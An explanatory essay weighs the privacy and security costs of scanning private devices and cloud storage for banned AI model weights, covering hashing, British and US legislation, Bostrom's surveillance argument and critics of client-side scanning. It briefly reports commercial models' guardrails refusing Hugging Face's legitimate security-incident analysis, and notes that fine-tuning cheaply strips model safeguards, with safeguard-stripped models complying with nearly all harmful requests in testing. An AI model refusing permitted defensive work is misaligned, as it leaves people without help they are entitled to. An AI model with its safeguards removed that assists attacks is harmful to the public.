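# Privacy costs of scanning devices and cloud storage for prohibited AI model weights

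## Model weights as files and the laws that would ban them

Scanning for prohibited model weights means automatically checking private computers, phones or cloud accounts for copies of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that is illegal to keep. The idea comes up because many AI models are files that anyone can copy once a developer has put them online. A government that later bans the model can close the download page, but that doesn't remove the copies on people's disks. Some people think the danger from a capable enough model would justify looking for those copies. Others think searching everybody's storage does more harm than the copies would. A third group would control chips and companies, and search private storage only where the police suspect someone. Almost all practical experience with scanning comes from searches for other material, mainly images of child sexual abuse, and only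 some of it applies to AI models.

### What the files contain

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. The developer sets them by training the model, running large amounts of data through it and adjusting the numbers to improve its outputs. The weights are stored in one or more files. Anyone with those files, suitable hardware and widely available software can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

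An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. "Open source" usually means more than that. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers release the weights but withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

The size of a model's files is the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes. Two bytes per parameter is common, but users often compress a model to about half a byte per parameter, a step called quantisation, and accept some loss of quality. Beam, which the American startup Reflection AI released in October 2026, has 501 billion parameters, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). It takes up roughly a terabyte at two bytes per parameter and about 250 gigabytes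 at half a byte. A model of four billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary laptop, takes up 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and 2 gigabytes at half a byte, about as much as a film.

Both large and small open-weight models are in wide use. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. Özcan and colleagues found that among the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025, some were about 400 times the size of others. In a search, a terabyte of weights stands out on a home computer in a way that 2 gigabytes among someone's videos and games does not. Storing a model is also much easier than running it. A cheap external drive can hold a model that its owner has no machine to run, and a possession offence, which makes it a crime just to hold something, would still cover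 that drive.

Model weights are easy to publish and hard to withdraw because they copy perfectly, and every copy can be used to make more. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A developer can attach licence terms, but these do little once the files are out. The same report mentions the allegation that Meta's open-weight models ended up in Chinese military use although the licence forbade it. People who hold the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards at little cost by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. A government that wants to withdraw a published model therefore has to find a growing number of altered versions as well as the original.

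### Hashes, scanners and encryption

The least computationally demanding way to recognise a known file is by its cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. Identical files give the same code, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Software can hash each file on a disk and compare the codes with a list of banned ones, without anyone looking at the files. Any alteration to a file prevents a match, including the fine-tuning and quantisation that people do for ordinary reasons. Approximate matching allows for such changes but produces some false positives, reporting lawful files as prohibited ones.

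Device scanning, also called client-side scanning, runs on a person's own computer or phone. In provider scanning, a cloud company scans the files that customers store on its servers.

What a scan can detect depends on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Many cloud companies encrypt the files they store but hold the keys themselves, so they can still read and scan them. With end-to-end encrypted storage, only the user has the keys, so a scan on the company's servers finds only scrambled data. Device scanning avoids this problem by inspecting a file on the user's own machine, before it is encrypted or after the user has unlocked it.

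### The British offence

The UK Parliament has already legislated against possessing one kind of model. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a new offence in England and Wales, and the next two sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. It covers making or adapting "a thing" for creating child sexual abuse images or helping to create them, and possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing "made or adapted" for that use. The definition of "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which plainly covers a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. None of the three sections took effect when the bill became law, and in late August 2026 the official text still marked them as prospective, meaning enacted but not in force.

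The phrase "made or adapted" narrows the offence considerably, because a general image model is not covered merely because someone could misuse it. In its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Home Office explains that the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise off-the-shelf models, for instance by training them on large amounts of abuse imagery or on the likeness of one particular child, and that it will not criminalise AI developers. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse material online, found a page of links to such models featuring 128 named victims. A test of purpose is hard to automate. Software cannot determine a model's purpose from the numbers in its file, so a scanner would have to work from a list of models that some authority had already examined and judged.

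The Act also provides a defence for anyone charged with possession who proves either that they received the generator without requesting it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. This burden of proof on the accused would matter if an automatic match had started the case. Other defences cover work to prevent or investigate crime, the intelligence agencies, and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ministers can also permit organisations to hold such models for testing.

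A company that hosts other people's files commits no offence if it did not know what a customer had uploaded and, on finding out, promptly removed the file or cut off access to it. Section 72 does not require hosts to search for prohibited files.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The British offence covers a narrow class of models built for an abhorrent use. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much broader proposal in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition includes a system that people can "easily" modify to reach that level, which is particularly important for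 open weights because anyone can modify them.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Developers would then need the department's approval before deploying an advanced system. Individuals who broke the prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison.

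The part of the bill that matters most to people who keep copies of models is its list of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) adds the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and reports that no person could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, but the sponsors' own statements support its reading of the bill's scope. They said in September that today's models can already hack into computers and automate AI research,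 which are both listed traits.

The conclusion Reason draws about the leading laboratories also applies to private holders. Hedlin cites an estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber capability by only four to seven months. If today's closed models have the hacking trait, published weights either have it already or soon will. The word "possess" would then cover a student with a copy on a hard drive.

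The bill is unlikely to pass the current Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. By November, Casar was discussing a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at AI that builds better AI. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators have meanwhile been drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models.

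### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The other American argument of 2026 was about China. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and in July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which one independent index ranked third among all models, open or closed. Moonshot promised to release the weights on 27 July. Within days, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused the company of large-scale covert distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another company's model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were an option. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, recounts both statements and reports a claim from a source close to the administration that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months.

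Officials were also considering milder tools. ChinaTechNews's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists procurement limits, cybersecurity warnings and the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that would block American access to a company's technology unless the government granted a licence. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to that list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

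Uren argues against an outright ban because the models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware, and can do security work that closed models refuse. When the model-sharing platform Hugging Face suffered an intrusion that July, the safety guardrails on commercial models blocked its analysis, so it used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* reports that more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denied supporting a ban and asked for mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

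MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, comes closest to addressing private copies. He calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea, but he wants the government to outlaw those that fail a safety assessment. He quotes the usual objection from the reporter Tony Peng, that weights "are shared globally in minutes", so a ban would stop only the law-abiding. MacCarthy answers that states ban guns and child pornography despite the same objection, and that a bad actor would still need a platform such as Hugging Face to download the model or a big cloud company's servers to run it, both within reach of US law. His answer is reasonable for a very large model that few people have copied, but it applies much less to a small one already on thousands of laptops.

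By mid-October the government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their makers on the Entity List, Zhou reports. Congress was considering narrower measures. A House bill, H.R. 10670, would stop federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern" and make them remove such software from their systems. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar rule on the Defense Department and extend it to "derivative models", including those made by fine-tuning, quantising or merging a restricted model. Any ban on private possession would need a comparable clause, or people could evade it by spending a few minutes altering a model. But the Pentagon would be inspecting its own computers, whereas enforcing a private ban would involve inspecting other people's.

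### Four ways to enforce a ban

None of these measures is known to order anyone to scan private storage for model weights. Section 72 creates an offence and leaves detection to ordinary policing. According to its sponsors' summary, the Sanders–Casar bill would have the new department monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The summary does not mention private devices or accounts. As Zhou describes them, the two procurement measures deal with what the government buys and runs. Scanning for weights is so far a question about how a ban might work in practice, and there are four broad answers.

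The most intrusive approach is to scan every device. The law would require the makers of phones, computers or operating systems to install software that checks everyone's files against a list of prohibited models and reports any match, whether or not anybody suspects the owner.

Scanning by cloud providers also requires no prior suspicion, but it covers only files uploaded to a company that holds the encryption keys. It misses files that stay on a home computer and files in end-to-end encrypted storage.

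In a suspect search, officers examine only the devices or accounts of a particular person, either under a judge's warrant or at a border. British border officers already scan some travellers' devices for known abuse images.

The last regime involves no search of private storage, so copies already on people's disks would stay there. The ban might still make possession a crime, but the authorities would enforce it against those who publish the weights, host the downloads, rent out computing power or sell the chips. MacCarthy's proposal works this way. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that export controls can still help after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

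## The case for searching private storage for banned models

Few people defend the whole argument for scanning everyone's files to find dangerous AI models. Different writers accept different parts of it, and several reject the rest. The argument starts from the claim that a ban can be worth having even though some people will break it.

MacCarthy compares a ban on models that fail a safety assessment to the bans on guns and child pornography. He reasons that an assessment is ineffective if a developer can fail it without consequence. He also expects a ban to reduce demand, because a banned model would move to the dark web, alongside stolen credit cards and illicit drugs, and ordinary companies and users would avoid it.

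MacCarthy is probably right about most users. A business would not build a product on an illegal model, and fewer people would host, compress or improve one. But he would enforce the ban through platforms and cloud companies, and does not propose searching anyone's computer. His worry about enforcement is over companies and data centres abroad that US law cannot reach, and his remedy is cooperation with China. He says little about people who already have the file on a drive at home.

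The case for searching private drives holds only if the last few copies of a banned model matter. If a single holder could use a model to kill millions, removing most of the copies might achieve very little. By contrast, each illegal gun can do a limited amount of harm, so a ban that removes most guns prevents much of the harm. The same is true of a ban on a model that helps people commit fraud.

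### Bostrom's argument for preventive policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains how a few people could cause catastrophic harm. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom regards this as luck and sees no guarantee that the next powerful discovery will be as hard to use.

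Bostrom argues that present-day states cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law. People's motives also vary widely, and some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean more than 70 people in a country of 70 million. He concludes that if a technology is destructive enough and easy enough to use, some of them will use it.

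Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability when it makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. A small nuclear bomb that took five semi-skilled people a year to build might not qualify, but a pathogen that took the same effort and could kill billions would.

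He then considers milder remedies. Secrecy fails because other people will rediscover the idea. Controls on materials work for uranium but not for things that are already everywhere. Punishment deters most people, but not those who are willing to die. He estimates that even halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to cause a catastrophe. It might take anywhere from one to many thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving a number lowers it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10 per cent of a range that spans three orders and 5 per cent of one that spans six.

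The same arithmetic applies to copies of a model. On these assumptions, a search that took the file away from half the dangerous people who have it would leave at least nine-tenths of the catastrophic risk. Bostrom's argument therefore supports scanning only if very few determined people can evade the scanner.

Bostrom's own remedy is preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output in total. The authorities would not need to break encryption, since they could see what people typed and what was on their screens. A file scanner would be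 far less intrusive, but it would also detect far less. It could find a banned file on a connected computer, but not one on a disconnected drive, and it could not show what the owner did with the model.

Bostrom's point about timing is more useful to a defender of scanning. A dangerous discovery might first be used within hours or days, but a surveillance system takes years to build, so he considers building the capability in advance and leaving it mostly unused. For model weights, that would mean installing scanners on people's devices before there was any catastrophic model to scan for.

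The argument supports policing only against acts that a very large supermajority of people strongly condemn. It also requires that police can observe the preparations in time and distinguish them from legal behaviour. Against a pathogen that could kill billions after one release, every country would have to take part. Bostrom writes that a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger all the others. A scanning law in Britain or the United States alone would not meet that condition.

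He also acknowledges that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions and allow an intolerant majority to impose its views on everyone else. A system built in advance and held in reserve would be "turnkey totalitarianism", available to whoever came to power. As a safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve the system's operation and releasing only the information needed for a particular decision. Scanning that reported only matches with banned files, which lawyers would call a contraband-only search, would partly achieve this limit on released information.

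Bostrom does not conclude that the surveillance would do more good than harm. He says it is an open question whether such a technology is waiting to be discovered, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none is. He would start with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, or having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers do not need their own machines. These measures would also hinder someone who had a dangerous model, because that person would still need materials to carry out its instructions.

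### Whether a model could be that dangerous

Most of Bostrom's examples are bombs, pathogens and runaway climate change. Applying his argument to weights requires showing that a file could enable one person to commit mass killing. Dario Amodei comes close to saying so in the statement on open weights that Anthropic published in July 2026. He worries that sufficiently capable models could quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He adds that monitoring how people use released weights is very hard.

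Yet Amodei rejects the ban that some US officials were considering, arguing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". That is a good objection to a rule that binds only businesses, but a supporter of scanning could agree with it and conclude that enforcement has to reach private individuals. Amodei prefers mandatory testing before release, eventually in every country. Özcan and colleagues would also act before publication, by basing the degree of openness on a risk assessment. Both proposals might prevent the next dangerous release, but neither would recover a model that people had downloaded before anyone recognised the danger.

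*Guardrails Under Test*, an August 2026 commentary from Tech Against Terrorism, tested 27 models with harmful requests. About a third of the nearly 2,500 graded responses gave a would-be attacker practical help, with a weapon or with plans to kill many people, that a web search would not have supplied. Two of the models had had their safeguards deliberately removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. Tech Against Terrorism has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI for operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths. That count covers AI tools in general, and the death toll is very far below Bostrom's threshold.

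The commentary best supports searching private storage where it describes running such a model at home, with no account, no logs and no provider who can cut off access. A company that runs a chatbot may notice a customer planning an attack. When someone plans one with a model on their own machine, the file may be the only sign the authorities could find before the person buys materials or tells somebody. The commentary does not draw this conclusion. It says none of its findings are "a case against publishing weights", and it recommends safety tests before release and obligations on companies that run models for others.

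### Levy and Robinson's defence of device scanning

Someone who accepts all of this might still think a scanner on every device is too dangerous to build. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) responds to that worry in the case of child abuse material. Ian Levy was then technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for codebreaking at its parent agency, GCHQ. They say the paper is not government policy.

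In "Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms", Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson argue that device scanning can't be called safe or unsafe in general, because the risks depend on the service and have to be analysed separately for each one. They also divide online child abuse into seven types, because a measure that works against one may be useless against another. Software that recognises known images can help to find offenders who exchange them. For grooming, in which an adult manipulates a child through conversation, they discuss a language model on the phone that could prompt the child to report the exchange to a moderator. For image scanning, they propose independent audits of the list of banned hashes and human review of the matches.

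This method would work for model weights too. Scanning uploads to a public model-sharing site has different risks from scanning every laptop, and a government could judge the two separately. Audits would matter at least as much, since a list of banned models could easily grow for commercial or diplomatic reasons.

Levy and Robinson also argue that devices already inspect their owners' files. Antivirus and fraud-detection tools read private data, and their findings can incriminate the user. The Internet Watch Foundation makes a similar argument in its *IWF Response to DSIT Consultation* (2026). Some encrypted services already check uploads for malicious software before encryption, so the charity wants the law to make all such services block child abuse images at the same point. It notes that Meta, Apple and Google already detect nudity in some of their encrypted services, and blames the absence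 of wider checks on a lack of will.

The precedent shows that companies can build such software, but it is less help in deciding whom the software should serve. People install antivirus tools to protect themselves and can usually switch them off. Even the check the charity proposes would only have to stop an upload. A device scanner for prohibited weights would report the device's owner to the authorities over a file the owner chose to keep and might never have sent to anyone.

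Other parts of Levy and Robinson's defence apply only to child abuse material. The two rely on an "almost universal intolerance" of the material, on the benefit to victims, and on child-protection organisations to compile the list of known images. The error rate they cite is for PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that recognises known images even after someone has altered them, so it does not apply to files of weights. They also decline to extend their reasoning to exceptional access, meaning special arrangements for the authorities to read encrypted data.

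Levy and Robinson concede that offenders can modify the software on their own devices, which especially weakens the case for scanning when the target is model weights. In a grooming case, the detector on the child's phone still works. But when offenders exchange images, nobody involved wants the detector to work. A person who keeps a banned model is in the same position as those offenders, because there is no victim's device to detect it. The people Bostrom worries about also have the most reason to disable the scanner.

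The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson replied to Levy and Robinson three months later in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022), disputing the benefits of searching even for abuse images. They had reported that referrals from the American clearing house for such material led British police to arrest or formally interview over 6,500 suspects in a year. Anderson estimated that this produced about 750 prosecutions, under 3 per cent of the 2019 total for indecent images. He granted that a search for known abuse images at least targets a specific crime. A search for listed models could be defended on the same ground once possession was an offence.

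### Contraband with lawful uses

A match with a general-purpose model proves much less than a match with a known abuse image, which comes close to proving a crime because ordinary people have no lawful reason to keep one. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that organisations choose open models for cost, privacy and control, and that the same competence lets a model reason like a chemist and understand explosives. Finding the file does not show whether its owner wanted it for those ordinary reasons or for help with explosives. Possessing a capable model also fails to meet Bostrom's condition of near-universal condemnation, since almost everyone condemns mass murder but many people see nothing wrong with keeping such a model.

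Dangerous pathogens are a better comparison for defenders of scanning. Smallpox virus has legitimate research uses, but governments forbid private individuals to keep it because the possible harm is enormous and the rule burdens hardly anyone. Defenders can say the same of a sufficiently dangerous model and argue that its lawful uses should count only if no permitted model can serve them. Someone who used the banned model for translation, for example, could switch to a permitted one in an afternoon.

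This is a strong reply, but it fails when the same ability is both useful and dangerous. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model after its 2026 intrusion because the commercial models refused to analyse the attack. Private individuals also never had a lawful opportunity to collect smallpox, whereas thousands of them may have downloaded a model before the government banned it. A fair law would have to give them time to delete it and a way to find out whether an altered version was also illegal.

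The comparison with abuse images is strongest for the image generators covered by the British offence, which are made or adapted for a purpose that almost everyone condemns. Those generators do terrible harm to particular children, but they do not threaten mass death, so Bostrom's argument gives no reason to search every device for them. A general model that could help someone create a pandemic might meet Bostrom's threshold, but it would probably also have many lawful users, so only the size of the danger could justify scanning every device for it.

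## The case that mass scanning harms everyone, whatever it looks for

Someone can accept that certain AI models are too dangerous for private hands and still oppose searching every device for them. Almost everyone scanned would have no such model, and opponents argue that scanning would harm these people even if the software never made a mistake.

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) makes this case in the most detail. Its 14 authors found no design for device scanning that would substantially help the police without putting law-abiding people's privacy and security at undue risk. They include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, who helped invent the encryption that protects internet traffic, and Ross Anderson, the critic of Levy and Robinson. The paper appeared two months after Apple announced a plan, which it later abandoned, to check iPhone photos against a list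 of known child abuse images.

### Searching without suspicion

Police sometimes covertly install monitoring software on a suspect's device, and a court may order an ex-offender to accept such software. In both cases there is a reason to watch that particular person. Scanning every device requires no such reason, and Abelson and colleagues call it "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed". They reason that a wiretap matters because it gives the state access to private content, and that a scanner does the same even though it runs on the owner's device. By this reasoning, a country that forbids bulk interception should also forbid bulk device scanning.

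They also think scanning is more intrusive than earlier proposals to weaken encryption. Those proposals would have let the police read messages in transit. A scanner can also search what people keep and never send, such as family photos and notes to themselves.

Apple's plan covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud, and users could avoid the scan by switching off photo backup. A search for banned models with the same exemption would miss anyone who downloaded a model once and kept it on their own devices. To be of much use, the search would have to cover all of a computer's storage, including external drives, which would make it broader than the system that *Bugs in our Pockets* criticised.

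The same objection applies to some cloud storage. Abelson and colleagues treat any space that is meant to be private as part of the user's own device, whatever technology it runs on. By that test, searching someone's personal cloud drive is like searching their laptop, but checking the models on a public download site is not. They accept that a large grey area lies between the two. Cloud customers agree to some scanning when they sign up and can take their files elsewhere, but a law that made every provider scan would remove that choice.

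Supporters of scanning can reply that the comparison with wiretapping is exaggerated, because an officer learns nothing unless the software finds a match.

### What a clean result tells the authorities

Balsa and Shvartzshnaider (2023) dispute that reply in *When PETs misbehave*. PETs are privacy-enhancing technologies, which include the hashing and on-device processing that scanner designers use to keep lawful files hidden. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider apply contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It defines privacy as information moving in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it, rather than as secrecy. A diagnosis can properly pass from a patient to a doctor, but passing it to an advertiser breaks the norms of medicine.

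Each norm specifies the information's sender, recipient, subject and type, and the condition on which it may be passed on, which Nissenbaum calls a transmission principle. For a wiretap in a liberal society, the principle is "with a warrant", so the police must first show a judge evidence against the suspect.

Balsa and Shvartzshnaider then argue that a scanner gives the state information about every device owner. If it finds illegal material, it reports the owner. If it sends no report, the authorities can infer that the device holds nothing on the list, provided the scanner works. Because no judge has considered evidence against any of these owners, scanning breaks the warrant norm for the innocent as well as the guilty.

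The argument shows that a clean scan reveals something, but for banned models it would usually be very little. Suppose one device in 10,000 holds a prohibited model. Before any scan, the authorities could be 99.99 per cent sure that a randomly chosen owner had none, and a perfect scanner would only remove the remaining 0.01 per cent of doubt. The lack of a warrant is a much stronger ground for complaint than the information revealed. A person whose house the police search every morning has a grievance even if the police never find anything and nobody expected them to.

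A scanner would reveal more if it did more than check files against a list. For example, if it sent the authorities a record of every large file so that they could look for altered models later, they would learn a lot about lawful owners.

Balsa and Shvartzshnaider also accept that breaking a norm is only a prima facie violation of privacy, which a good enough justification can override. Nissenbaum's theory favours established norms, some of which are bad. To judge a new flow of information, one has to weigh its costs and benefits for the people affected, then its moral and political implications, and then whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Someone who shares Bostrom's fears could accept all of this and argue that the warrant norm developed when nobody could keep the means of mass killing on a laptop. Under contextual integrity, the burden of proof is on the person who wants to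 scan, but the theory doesn't determine whether a particular model is dangerous enough to justify scanning.

### Changing the list

A scanner built for one purpose can serve another. Abelson and colleagues write that only policy decisions would keep a scanner for abuse images from searching for other material that interests a government, and that a software update could extend it from pictures to text, voice or video. They expect pressure to widen the scanning to come from courts and companies as well as ministers. A judge might order a search for intimate images shared without consent, and copyright owners might then sue to have their material added. When they wrote, the EU was already discussing scanning for terrorism and organised crime.

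A scanner for model weights would be even easier to redirect. PhotoDNA and similar programs recognise only images, but a cryptographic hash works on any file. Software that checks every file on a disk for a banned model could also look for a leaked government document or a banned book, without any new code, as soon as someone added its hash to the list.

The list of models could also grow for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The American complaint against Moonshot, for instance, was commercial and diplomatic. If every American computer had already contained a scanner, adding Kimi K3 to its list would have been an easy way to put pressure on the company, and it would have harmed people who had downloaded the model lawfully.

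A list of banned model weights would be easier to check than a list of abuse images. Abelson and colleagues complain that users cannot check what a scanner is looking for. With abuse images this is almost unavoidable, since hardly anyone may lawfully hold the originals and compare them with the list. But a banned open-weight model was once public, so the government could publish each model's name beside its hash, and researchers with an authorised copy could confirm that the two matched. Unexplained entries would then stand out. This would only work for exact hashes, and a hostile government could still keep a second list secret, but in a country with independent courts and a free press it would be harder to add entries unnoticed.

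### New ways to attack or break a device

Most phones and computers have security flaws. Abelson and colleagues argue that a scanner gives whoever exploits those flaws a ready-made tool for searching the device, and that the attacker could be a hostile state, a criminal or the owner's partner. An attacker might also use the scanner to frame someone. Anyone with a few minutes at a shared laptop could copy a 2-gigabyte banned model into an obscure folder and leave the scanner to report the laptop's owner. Under the British offence, the owner would then have to prove that they had no reason to suspect what the file was.

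Accidents are a separate danger, and the worst recent example involved security software. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers' computers a routine data file describing new threats. On Windows machines, the file caused the company's program to read outside its allotted memory. Because that program runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time.

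CrowdStrike's program had been running normally until new data sent to it caused the crash, and a scanner for banned models would need the same kind of frequent update as people altered the models and the authorities listed the new versions. In April 2010, an update to the antivirus company McAfee's list of viruses caused its software to mistake an essential part of Windows XP for a virus, which left computers restarting repeatedly. A compulsory scanner would be on far more machines than either product, so one bad update could do far more damage. Sending updates to a few machines first would reduce that risk, and CrowdStrike promised to do so after the outage.

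A scanner can read a user's files without running in the kernel, but it needs deep access to the system to resist the owner of a banned model who wants to switch it off. Makers of online games face the same problem with players who cheat, and some of them install anti-cheat software in the kernel. In August 2022 the security company Trend Micro reported that criminals had copied the anti-cheat component of the game *Genshin Impact* onto victims' computers and used its privileges to shut down antivirus software before installing ransomware. The attack didn't require victims to have the game.

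These cases show that scanning would reduce security even for people who had nothing to do with banned models, whatever the scanner was looking for. None of the cases involved a government scanner, however, and they can't be used to calculate how often one would fail.

### What people accept, and how they behave when watched

*Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning* (Geierhaas et al., 2023) surveyed a representative sample of Germans about scanning on devices and in the cloud for five kinds of crime: child sexual abuse material, terrorism, drug trafficking, drug use and tax evasion. Most respondents accepted device scanning against child abuse and terrorism, but support was significantly lower for the less serious offences. Only about 20 per cent of supporters said they were not concerned about abuse of the system.

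This is awkward for opponents who speak on behalf of the public, but it also gives some support to their worry that scanning will be extended to new targets. The respondents approved of scanning only for particular crimes, and many would have stopped supporting a system that was later extended to tax evasion. The survey did not ask about AI models. A government would probably describe a banned model as a terrorist's weapon, while someone who kept it for programming might see the offence as closer to drug use. Whether people accepted the search could depend on which description they believed. Survey answers are also a weak guide to how the same people would feel once the software was on their phones.

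Abelson and colleagues predict a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech or reading because someone might be watching. Most of the evidence comes from the period after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months. Views dropped abruptly after the revelations, by between a fifth and a third depending on the calculation, and the longer-term trend turned downwards. Reading an encyclopedia article about a terrorist group is legal, so at least some of the missing readers were probably avoiding something they had a right to do.

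Marthews and Tucker found a similar pattern in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, which used Google data for 282 search terms in 11 countries. Searches declined for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Both studies compare behaviour before and after a single event, so other changes around the same time could explain part of the result. For instance, the Boston Marathon bombing had raised interest in terrorism two months before Snowden's disclosures, and that interest would have faded anyway.

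An experiment can deal with this problem by reminding only some participants of surveillance. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Stoycheff did this with 255 people in the United States, then asked whether they would comment on an invented Facebook post about American air strikes. Awareness of monitoring made some participants less willing to express an opinion they thought was unpopular, chiefly those who considered the monitoring justified. This is worrying if it holds more widely, because it suggests that people can support surveillance and still censor themselves in response to it. But the sample was small, and the participants only reported how they would respond to an invented post.

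Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), however, examined web use over the same period and concluded that the public's privacy behaviour had hardly changed. The findings are compatible, since a person may avoid a sensitive search without installing a privacy tool. But Preibusch's finding counts against the claim that surveillance transforms how most people use the internet.

All these studies concern reading, searching and speaking. A scanner that looked only for a few listed files would give people less reason to avoid a Wikipedia article than an agency that recorded their browsing would. It would be more likely to discourage people from using lawful AI models. A student who was unsure whether a fine-tuned model counted as an altered version of a banned one might decide not to download any open-weight model. MacCarthy counts lower demand for banned models as a benefit of a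 ban, but demand for permitted models would fall somewhat too. Studies of Wikipedia readers can't be used to estimate the size of that effect.

### Howard's objection to concentrated power

The researcher and teacher Jeremy Howard objects to the ban as well as to the search. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) was a response to proposals that governments license the development of the most capable models. Howard starts from the claim that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never help to cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. He concludes that the only way to prevent misuse is to stop people from having the model and let them use a restricted service, such as a chatbot, instead.

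People inside the company could still fine-tune the full model, study its weights and use it to build better models, while outsiders could not. If AI becomes extremely powerful, Howard expects this unequal access to lead to unequal power over society. Competitors would have to pay to train their own model or steal one. The law would then leave the most powerful technology to large companies, rich states and thieves, and deny it to law-abiding people who could not afford to train a model.

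Howard also argues that the restrictions would lead to general surveillance, because people could connect their home computers over the internet and train a model together, using the same graphics processors that run video games. He quotes a paper by the policy researcher Yonadav Shavit, who warned that exhaustive enforcement through hardware would require policing people's use of their personal computers and called this "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Shavit presented this as a limit on what governments should do, but Howard replies that the controls would not work without such policing.

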